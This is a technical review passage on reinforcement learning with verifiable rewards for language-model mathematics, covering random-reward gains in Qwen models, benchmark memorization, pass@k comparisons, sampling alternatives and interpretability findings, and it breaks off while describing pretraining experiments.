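In June 2025, researchers running zero RL rewarded answers at random instead of checking them, and a Qwen base model still made almost three quarters of its usual gain on a standard mathematics test. A month later, another team found that Qwen models could complete many of that test's questions from memory. Gains by Qwen models on older tests are therefore poor evidence of better reasoning. On newer tests, correct rewards have produced clearly better results than random ones.

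### Five ways to reward an answer

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same questions under five different rewards. The base model started at 49.4% on MATH-500. These are its gains after 300 training steps:

| Reward | An attempt scores 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | it matches the reference answer | 29.1 points |
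| Majority vote | it matches the base model's most common answer in 64 tries | 27.1 points |
| Wrong answer | it matches a wrong answer that the base model often gives | 24.1 points |
| Random | a coin comes up heads | 21.4 points |
| Format | it puts any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

Even when attempts were rewarded at random with a probability of only one in a thousand, the model eventually gained 15 to 20 points. It stayed the same only when the probability was zero, which made all the rewards identical.

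In two other model families, Llama and OLMo, models trained with meaningless rewards mostly failed to improve or got worse. OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved only with rewards that carried some information about the right answer.

Part of Qwen's gain comes from a starting score that was too low. The same team reports in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that replacing Qwen's default prompt with meaningless placeholder text raised its MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the base model when the base model's prompt includes a few worked examples, which requires no training. By that standard, a 21.4-point gain over a score obtained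 with a poor prompt is not impressive.

### A habit of writing Python

A prompt can only bring out what a model already does, so Shao and colleagues looked for an existing behavior that training might have strengthened. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers. It had no way to run the code, so it predicted the output and continued from there. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it.

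All the weak and meaningless rewards made the habit more common, and random rewards raised its frequency to 95.6%. Correct rewards also made it more common at first, but it then declined as the model got better at reasoning in words. Correct rewards therefore seem to have had an effect that the others did not.

The researchers also changed the habit directly. Making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the model's score by 15.0 points without training but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6. The format reward stopped helping when they withheld it from answers containing Python. But the wrong-answer reward still produced its full MATH-500 gain under the same restriction, so Python cannot be the whole explanation.

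By a rough calculation, raising the share of answers that use Python from 65% to 95.6% would have added about 10 points, half of the gain from random rewards, if accuracy with and without Python had stayed the same. Shao and colleagues suggest that the model also learned to repeat itself less.

Different models benefit from different habits. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2% of its answers but did better when it didn't write code. When it was trained with rewards that changed this habit, nearly all of its improvement came from questions on which it stopped writing code.

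### How clipping could turn noise into a signal

It is not obvious why random rewards would strengthen any habit. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so on average random rewards raise an attempt's probability as much as they lower it, whether or not the attempt is correct. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping upsets this balance.

Clipping depends on $\rho$, here the probability ratio for a single token. With random rewards, the average push on the token's probability is proportional to

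$$G(\rho) = \begin{cases} +\mu & \text{if } \rho < 1-\varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon \le \rho \le 1+\varepsilon \\ -\mu & \text{if } \rho > 1+\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is a positive number. Above the upper limit, clipping cancels the upward pushes but keeps the downward ones, so the probability tends to fall back. Below the lower limit, it does the reverse.

The balance fails for tokens that are already very likely. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give an example with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. If a token starts at a probability of 0.5, clipping resists further change once the probability leaves the range from 0.4 to 0.6. For a token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. If chance makes this token more likely, clipping never pushes it back down, but the lower limit of 0.68 still stops it from falling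 far. Over many updates, the most likely tokens should become even more likely, and in Qwen2.5-Math these probably include those that start a Python solution.

To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. In one, they made a single update from each set of attempts, so that $\rho$ always equals 1. Without clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain; some runs improved by chance and others got worse.

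*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping explanation. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, the 2025 paper objects that the clipping bias is too small to carry a signal and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. The 2025 paper instead attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model, because a more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

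### Completing test questions from memory

Wu and colleagues proposed that random rewards help Qwen recall answers it has already seen. To check for memorization, they gave models the beginning of a test question and asked them to complete it. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question, which asks when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and then solved it correctly.

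The table shows how often two models reproduced the rest of a question word for word from its first 60%:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (American school contests) | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.0% of those from LiveMathBench. Its pretraining data almost certainly contained many of the MATH-500 questions, because skill at guessing how questions end would have helped on newer tests like LiveMathBench too.

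The gains from meaningless rewards follow the same pattern. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, random rewards raised the model's score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, while rewards for correct answers raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, rewards for correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. But a 10-point gain on either contest is only about three questions.

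*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looked for the layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. Its evidence is less direct because it counted a question as leaked whenever the model's answer went from wrong to right during training, which would include any question the model had learned to solve.

### Arithmetic that no website contains

To rule out memorized answers, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions of a given length and tested it on 300 others. Because the correct answers often had many decimal places, the researchers gave partial credit for close answers.

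With correct rewards, the model improved steadily on both 5-step and 10-step expressions, and its average reward exceeded the base model's best result in 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most small gains on the 5-step expressions and even smaller ones on the 10-step expressions. Inverting the correct rewards quickly ruined performance.

Wu and colleagues concluded that leaked questions, rather than Qwen's mathematical strength, explain the success of random rewards. Their comparison with MATH-500 does not isolate the effect of leakage, because the new test also requires long, exact calculation and its reward gives partial credit. Their account of clipping offers another reason for the difference in results. The tokens in MATH-500 answers were already very likely, whereas a typical token in a 10-step calculation had a probability of about 0.5, where clipping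 gives it no advantage. Tokens could be likely because the method is familiar, even if the model has not memorised the answer.

### Wrong labels that were right

The success of the wrong-answer reward depended partly on faulty data. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the supposedly wrong answers that Shao and colleagues had used as labels and removed the 16.4% they identified as correct. These had been marked wrong because some questions had several valid answers and because the checker sometimes failed to recognise the right answer in a different form.

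Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 12,769 questions that remained. Their tests included AIME 2025 and AMC 2024, both newer than the base model. The model trained on wrong labels did no better than one trained with a format reward, and it scored 8.5 to 10 points below one trained on correct labels. The remaining gain from wrong labels could therefore have come from learning to present an answer properly.

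Training on random labels left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting scores. This is consistent with the coin-flip result, because with a random label an attempt is rewarded only if it gives one particular number, which is nearly always wrong, whereas a coin flip favours no answer.

### Olmo 3's attempt at a clean test

Outsiders cannot search Qwen's pretraining data for test questions, because Alibaba has not released it. Ai2 publishes its models' training text, so its researchers could check for leaks directly. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a set of models that Ai2 trained by zero RL from its 7-billion-parameter base model.

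For mathematics, they combined four existing collections of questions and removed near-duplicates and questions that overlapped with the pretraining data or the tests. They also dropped questions that the base model solved in all eight attempts. About 13,300 questions remained.

The model's scores on AIME 2024 and 2025 rose sharply during the first few hundred steps and then more slowly. They ended close to those of DAPO, an earlier zero RL system that started from the much larger Qwen2.5-32B and trained for about ten times as many steps. So zero RL can produce large gains without leaked test questions.

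The researchers then repeated the training with random rewards, a control that the conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends for work of this kind. They reasoned that if the base model had memorised the tests, random rewards should lead it to produce the memorised answers. Scores stayed flat or fell on every test.

Olmo 3 RL-Zero can test whether reinforcement learning works without leaked questions, but not whether it works without human or machine-written demonstrations, because the base model's mid-training data included reasoning traces. An earlier version of the base model, with too little reasoning data in its mid-training, did not learn to write longer answers, backtrack or check its work.

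### Random rewards can work without leaks

A model's failure to improve with random rewards now looks like weaker evidence than it did in 2025. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its development on newly generated arithmetic word problems. Even correct rewards barely helped checkpoints from early in pretraining. By the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy from 2.5% by an average of 79.5 percentage points, while random rewards raised it by 4.3 points.

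Soon after mid-training began, random rewards raised accuracy from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points. The problems were new, so leaked questions cannot explain the gain. But only four of the eight runs made large gains, and across twelve mid-training versions the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to this gain of 26.8.

Mao and colleagues also trained two versions of the model on the same attempts with the same random rewards. With one set of attempts, the version from early mid-training gained 13.7 points on average and the version from the end of pretraining gained 2.9. With the other set, the average gains were 4.5 and 0.6. The number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward was the same for both versions, so it cannot explain the difference, and something about the model itself must matter too.

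In one experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. With random rewards, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. They acknowledge that the model may only have learned to produce its answers more reliably. The questions and rewards could not have taught it arithmetic, so it must already have had the necessary ability.

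Late in its mid-training, OLMo-3-7B also made large gains from random rewards on these simple problems. Ai2's control showed no such gains on harder tests, which suggests that the effect depends on the task. Results vary so much between runs that a few runs without gains cannot rule out leaked test questions on their own, so Ai2's direct search of the training data is stronger evidence.

### Which results still hold

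The most doubtful results are large gains on MATH-500 by Qwen2.5 models, especially when researchers use them to promote a training method that needs few or no reference answers. Shao and colleagues retested two such methods, one that rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer and one that trains on a single question. Both worked on Qwen models but rarely on others. Open-Reasoner-Zero also used Qwen2.5 models, so its MATH-500 gains need support from newer tests. AIME 2024 is a safer test for Qwen than MATH-500, but it is not free of leaked questions either.

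The gains that Zeng and colleagues found outside the Qwen family are harder to dismiss. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had memorised little of MATH-500, and random rewards did not help it. Results on contests held after a base model's cutoff also remain valid, including R1-Zero's score on CNMO 2024 and the AIME 2025 score in DeepSeek's Qwen2-Math control.

Even with correct rewards, part of the gain can come from a change in how the model begins its answers. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base by zero RL after removing questions that duplicated AIME 2022 or 2023. Its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model usually began its answers with "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word raised its score to 13.2%, which accounts for about a third of the full gain.

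The researchers then had the base model generate each answer, but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, which was about 4% of the time. This raised the score to 18.4%. Using the base model's most likely token at such points instead, after the same opening word, gave a score of only 14.7%. Making the base model's most likely tokens even more likely, as clipping is supposed to do under random rewards, would therefore leave out much of the gain from training on correct answers.

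## Counting the problems a model can solve before and after training

Correct rewards nearly doubled the AIME score of Qwen3-4B-Base, but a higher score on single attempts may only mean that the model succeeds more often on problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers test this by giving the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem. In 2025 they found that base models usually matched the trained models after tens or hundreds of attempts, which suggests that training had mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Critics replied that some of those late successes were lucky, and that longer training or larger models might do more.

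### Estimating pass@k

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and B in none. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. Averaging over the two problems gives:

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 45.0% |
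| 8 | 49.1% | 50.0% |
| 9 | 51.6% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 86.3% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50.0% |

For a single attempt, the trained model is the better choice because it is right four times as often. But from the ninth attempt on, the base model solves more problems, because it still has a small chance of solving B, which training removed.

In practice nobody knows the true success rates. Researchers make $n$ attempts at each problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and average this quantity over the problems:

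$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, there are 120 ways to pick three, and 56 of them contain no correct attempt. Pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or 53.3%. Using all 120 groups gives a steadier estimate than making three attempts and seeing whether one succeeds.

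That advantage disappears when $k$ equals $n$, because there is only one group to pick. A single correct attempt then counts as a solved problem. A model with a true success rate of one in 1,024 will succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts only 63% of the time, so the pass@k score at the largest $k$ can change from run to run.

Developers also use pass@k to judge base models before any reinforcement learning. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, recommends pass@k for hard problems because base models often make formatting errors and their results vary a lot between attempts. Worked examples in the prompt would reduce those errors, but on hard problems they can limit how long the model reasons.

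### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their trained versions at values of k up to 1,024. For mathematics they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the versions that Zeng and colleagues had trained by zero RL. They also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, which were known for high AIME scores. The six tests ranged from grade-school problems to AIME 2024. Each pair of models got the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens.

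The trained models led at small k. As k increased, the base models' scores rose faster and overtook theirs, usually at tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, a trained model's initial lead of nearly 30 points eventually disappeared.

The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models had missed. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had missed. The programming models had already been instruction-tuned, though, so they are not examples of zero RL.

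Yue and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 contest problems, and followed the scores as training went on:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
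| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 barely fell. After that, the model kept improving on its training problems but gained only 3.2 points on new ones, and its pass@256 on new problems fell by 4.4. At 128 questions a step, 450 steps are about 29 passes through the 2,000 problems, compared with 1.6 passes for R1-Zero. Some of the drop in pass@256 may therefore come from training repeatedly on a small set of problems.

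A comparison of six training algorithms supports the same conclusion. With 256 attempts per problem (k = 256), three of the trained models solved slightly more new problems than the base model and three solved slightly fewer. On MATH-500, all six solved slightly more. The experiments therefore give stronger evidence that training lets a model solve few additional problems than that it necessarily makes the model unable to solve some it could solve before.

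Yue and colleagues attribute the result to the same pretraining that makes zero RL possible. Pretraining makes the model's attempts sensible enough to earn rewards, but nearly all of them resemble what the base model would have written anyway. An attempt that strays far from this is usually nonsense, so training discourages it. Raising the number of attempts per training question from 8 to 32 improved pass@128 slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. Making the trained model's output as random as the base model's also closed only part of the gap.

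Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model, provided further evidence. The trained model's answers had low perplexity for the base model, meaning that the base model could easily have written them. This check covered only two AIME problems, so the results on solved problems are more informative.

### Distillation is different

Distillation gave the opposite result. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the version that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces, and the distilled model solved substantially more problems than the base model at every k they tested. They concluded that a model can learn new ways of reasoning from a stronger teacher through distillation, whereas reinforcement learning stays within what the base model can already do.

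The result also shows that pass@k can detect expansion when it happens. But R1's own reasoning came largely from reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which is about a hundred times larger than the small models in these experiments. The experiments do not settle whether that training went beyond what DeepSeek-V3-Base could already do.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

With enough attempts, a model can guess a short answer correctly by luck. Each AIME problem has a thousand possible answers, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would get at least one correct answer on about 64% of the problems, or 19 of the 30. Language models don't guess this evenly, but their lucky guesses also count as solutions, so pass@1024 on AIME needs a check on the reasoning.

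Yue and colleagues made two such checks. They removed AIME problems that the base model could occasionally answer without reasoning, which left 18, and the curves looked much the same. They also read the traces for the hardest problems that each model solved. On grade-school math, the base model had at least one valid trace for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model.

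These judgements can be generous. In one trace that the researchers print as correct, the base model answers a problem about 900 residents and the items they own. It first gets an impossible negative number, writes that there must be an error, and fails a second time before reaching the right answer, 73. Its final method is sound, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. Both sums are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when it subtracts one from the other.

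In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one attempt has both a correct answer and a correct, complete trace. They used a small DeepSeek reasoning model to judge the traces and checked its reliability by hand. By this measure, the zero RL model DAPO-Qwen-32B beat its base model at every k up to 1,024.

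They also gave a mathematical reason why rewarding answers can improve reasoning. Let $p_c$ be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that faulty reasoning does. For a large group of attempts, the average GRPO advantage approaches

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{ for correct reasoning and } \ \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{ for faulty reasoning,}$$

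where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If 10% of attempts reason correctly, with $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the two advantages are about +1.42 and −0.16. Training therefore favours sound reasoning on average even though the reward ignores the trace, as long as sound reasoning is more likely to end in the right answer.

The formula is also compatible with elicitation, since it describes how correct reasoning becomes more common once it appears among the attempts.

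The two teams disagree about how often base models reach the right answer by reasoning, and they studied different models. A judge that requires complete reasoning may mark down a base model's terse solutions, while readers looking for one acceptable trace may overlook slips like those above. Yue and colleagues checked only a few dozen problems by hand, while Wen and colleagues covered far more but got a result that depends on the judge.

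Programming should be a fairer test, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found that the untrained models caught up on programming problems too. But Wen and colleagues cite experiments by Chen and colleagues in which a trained model kept its lead on recent programming problems at every k up to 1,024. Lucky guesses can explain some of the disagreement about mathematics, but not the disagreement about programming.

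### Longer training and larger models

Another reply, from Mingjie Liu and colleagues in *ProRL* (short for prolonged reinforcement learning, 2025), was that the training had been too short and too narrow. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's group suspected that earlier experiments had kept to one subject, such as mathematics, and had stopped before the models really began to explore. Liu's group reported new patterns of reasoning after longer training but also acknowledged losses in pass@k.

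In Yue and colleagues' table, pass@256 fell steadily as training continued, so more training steps do not help by themselves. The table does not test the rest of the argument, because the model was trained only on mathematics and many times on the same problems. A better test would train the model on a steady supply of new problems in several subjects.

Ring-Zero, which applied zero RL to models with 104 billion and a trillion parameters, reported a different result. Tang and colleagues found that pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They describe this as a discovery phase, when the model learns to solve more problems, followed by a sharpening phase, when it solves them more reliably.

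The early rise could be real expansion, but better formatting could also cause it. Suppose a base model reasons correctly in 1% of attempts, but the checker can read only a tenth of its answers. Its measured success rate is then 0.1%, and its pass@1024 is about 64%. If training fixes only the format, pass@1024 rises to almost 100% even though the model reasons no better. Longer answers could have a similar effect. Tang and colleagues themselves write that training unlocked latent abilities, and that what the model learned in pretraining is a rigid upper bound.

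Even so, their result shows that pass@k does not have to fall. Ring-Zero's models were far larger than Qwen2.5-7B and made twice as many attempts per question. It is unclear whether model size, the number of attempts or the variety of training problems made the difference.

### Searching the base model instead of training it

If reinforcement learning mainly makes good answers more common, better sampling from the base model should have a similar effect. Aayush Karan and Yilun Du tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025). They noted that the base model tends to give good reasoning a high probability, so their sampling method favoured high-probability answers.

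Their method samples from

$$p_{\text{power}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha},$$

where $y$ is a complete answer to question $x$. Zhang and colleagues, who later tested the method, used the original setting of $\alpha = 4$. If one answer is twice as likely as another under the base model, it becomes 16 times as likely. Lowering the temperature also favours likely text, but it does so one token at a time, and a token that looks good at first can lead only to poor continuations. The power method compares whole answers. It cannot calculate the probabilities of all possible answers, so it repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and tends to keep the versions that the base model finds more likely.

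Karan and Du reported that this method matched reinforcement learning on single attempts and sometimes beat it, without any training or answer checker. The method requires much more computation for every answer.

The method did much worse when Zhang and colleagues tried it on newer models and harder problems, with answers limited to 8,192 tokens:

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
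|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH-500 | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH-500 | 76.0% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 46.2% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2025 | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |

On MATH-500, power sampling produced only about a fifth to a quarter of the gain from reinforcement learning. Its apparent gain on AIME 2025 almost disappears when compared with taking the most likely token at each step, which scored 13.3%. On AIME, power sampling also roughly doubled the share of answers that ended in repetition and nearly doubled the share with no final answer. A model can assign high probability to repetitive text, so probability is an imperfect guide to quality. The method may work better with other models or a longer output limit, but on these hard problems the trained model did more than favour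 the base model's likely answers.

### A few decisions and most of the gain

In Zhang and colleagues' replacement experiment, the trained model chose only about 4% of the tokens, but its choices strongly affected the text the base model wrote around them. The combined system's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, almost as long as the trained model's and nearly twice as long as the base model's.

The researchers also measured pass@k on 120 AIME problems:

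| Attempts (k) | Qwen3-4B-Base | Trained model | Combined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The base model again caught up, this time at 256 attempts. But the combined system solved more problems than the trained model, by 6.1 points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The combined system's lead over the base model is less certain. Randomly alternating between complete answers from the two models was much less effective, reaching only 61.5%.

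The combined system seems to have done better because its answers were more varied. In 16 attempts at a problem, the base model used an average of 15.6 different openings, the trained model 3.2 and the combined system 9.7. Reinforcement learning had made the model better at certain decisions but also more repetitive, and the combined system kept much of the improvement with less of the repetition. A trained model's pass@256 can therefore understate the value of what it has learned.

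Simple rules could not reproduce the useful decisions. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write "Wait" whenever it started a new section after a formula, its pass@1 fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. The trained model uses the word often, but at points where a check is useful. In successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three quarters of the trained model's changes were ordinary changes of wording, and only about 2% were opening or pause words such as "Wait".

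### What changes inside the model

Other researchers looked for signs of new abilities in the network's internal activity. They used sparse autoencoders, which break this activity into features that each respond to something fairly specific, such as an arithmetic sign or the start of a new paragraph. Separately trained autoencoders number their features differently, which makes it hard to follow a feature through training. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training a single autoencoder on activity from the starting model and all its later checkpoints.

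The main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, so this was not zero RL. The changes were small, gradual and concentrated in about ten features near the output. Features for arithmetic signs, formula boundaries and new reasoning steps strengthened, while features for the things and units mentioned in the problem weakened.

To find out whether those changes caused the higher scores, Du and colleagues added the strengthened features to the starting model's activity without training it:

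| | Starting model | With added features | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer in the required format | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Right answer in any format | 27.5% | 33.3% | 30.8% |
| Answer in the required format, right or wrong | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

The model could often solve the problems before training but failed to present its answers properly. A short period of reinforcement learning mainly fixed the presentation, as did adding the features. When the researchers instead trained for 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The checker accepting more formats cannot explain this increase, so longer training did improve the model's mathematics somewhat.

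In another test, Du and colleagues picked 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterward. They gave the base model 64 attempts at each. It solved all 29 at least once, and 91% of them within 16 attempts.

This fits the elicitation view, but the test was easy to pass because the base model already succeeded on 23.5% of its attempts at these problems, even though its single most likely answer was wrong. Problems it solved once in a thousand attempts would have been more informative. The same paper reports that putting worked examples in the prompt raised a base model's score on grade-school problems from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly the 76.0% it reached through reinforcement learning. On the harder MATH-500, worked examples raised the score only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 61.4%.

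The researchers also found a set of features the model needed for arithmetic. Suppressing them in the trained model cut its score on grade-school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, but strengthening them in the base model produced only a small part of the gain from training. The features stayed active while the trained model wrote an answer but faded in the base model. In this case, reinforcement learning seems to have taught the model to sustain a computation it could already start.

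*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) also followed features through training and examined problems the base model fails. The researchers sorted problems by the base model's results in eight attempts, then trained a separate copy of the model on each of 30 problems. Training on a problem the base model had solved at least once usually preserved or improved scores on other problems. Training on a problem it had failed all eight times had effects ranging from strong improvement to severe damage. Every copy still scored zero on the test problems that the base model had failed all eight times.

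Training on one problem is an extreme case, but it shows that learning from rare successes can reinforce guesses. On a geometry problem, the model earned the reward by writing only the answer, 40. If one attempt in eight succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65, whether it came from a good idea or a guess. Features related to reasoning became active on the hardest problems, but this helped only when the model also produced a successful solution.

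### A success rate that is tiny but not zero

A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, including a correct solution to any problem. If reinforcement learning counted as expanding a model's abilities only when the trained model solved a problem that the base model could never solve, expansion would hardly ever happen.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, suggest a more practical definition. What matters is a model's accessible support, meaning everything it can produce within a realistic number of attempts and amount of computation. Making such behaviour more common is elicitation. Bringing new behaviour within reach is what they call creation, which corresponds to expansion. They divide training into four regimes:

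| Regime | Before training | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | The model already behaves this way in ordinary use, and the training signal covers the behaviour well | Makes the behaviour more reliable |
| Tail reweighting | The model succeeds rarely, but often enough to notice in many attempts | Can make the rare success common |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Success requires a series of unlikely steps, so ordinary sampling practically never gets there | Needs help, such as search, tools or feedback on partial solutions |
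| Unsupported | The model gives the behaviour no probability at all | Has nothing to reinforce without new information |

Li and Liu ran no experiments, and propose only a way to classify results. Most of the problems studied by Yue and colleagues and by Du and colleagues fall under tail reweighting, because the base model solved them within a few hundred attempts.

The name of that regime comes from a formula. If training maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base model, the best possible result multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. (This $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, not Wen and colleagues' chance of a lucky answer.) For a reward of 1 or 0, a success rate of $p$ becomes

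$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a success rate of 0.1% rises to 95.7%, and a rate of one in a million rises to 2.2%. A rate of exactly zero stays at zero. A large rise in pass@1 can therefore come entirely from solutions that the base model already produced.

For R1-Zero, the formula puts almost no limit on how much training can raise the odds of a correct answer. DeepSeek used a $\beta$ of 0.001 and kept updating the reference model. That $\beta$ alone would multiply the odds by about $10^{434}$. The practical constraint was that the model had to produce a correct answer during training, which is very unlikely at a success rate of one in a million.

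Practice on easier problems could make a difference here. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the base model gets each one right 25% of the time. It will solve the whole problem only about once in a million attempts, even though each step is well within its reach. If easier problems teach it to get each step right 90% of the time, it will solve the whole problem in 35% of attempts.

This is elicitation if we look at the individual steps, but expansion if we count the problems solved. Li and Liu would probably call it barrier-crossing, although they expect that rewards alone won't be enough and that search, tools or other help will be needed. Their argument is strongest when the trained model stays close to the base model. But the model changes over thousands of updates, so the one attempting the hard problem is no longer the base model, and a good sequence of problems may provide some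 of the help they have in mind.

Pass@k alone cannot show how often this happens. A base model that fails a problem in all 1,024 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as about 0.3%, so it might solve the problem in a few hundred more attempts, or it might be unable to solve it at all. A success after training could also depend on a similar solution in the pretraining text. Researchers can test this directly by training small models on text they have written, so they know which steps and combinations of steps the base model has seen.

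## Experiments that control what the base model has read

Researchers have pretrained small models on text they chose themselves and then applied reinforcement learning. The models usually converged on one way of writing solutions that was already in that text. They also learned to solve longer problems than any they had read, provided they could already solve some that were slightly longer. Some models learned to chain operations they had only seen separately, but others never did, even though they had mastered each operation.

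### Which way of writing solutions survives

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical documents and on different mixtures of machine-written solutions. Three of the collections have formats that a program can recognise:

| Collection | Problems | Form of the solutions | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | A Python function | GPT-3.5 |
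| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Python code between special tags | Mixtral-8x7B |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Ordinary prose | Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct |

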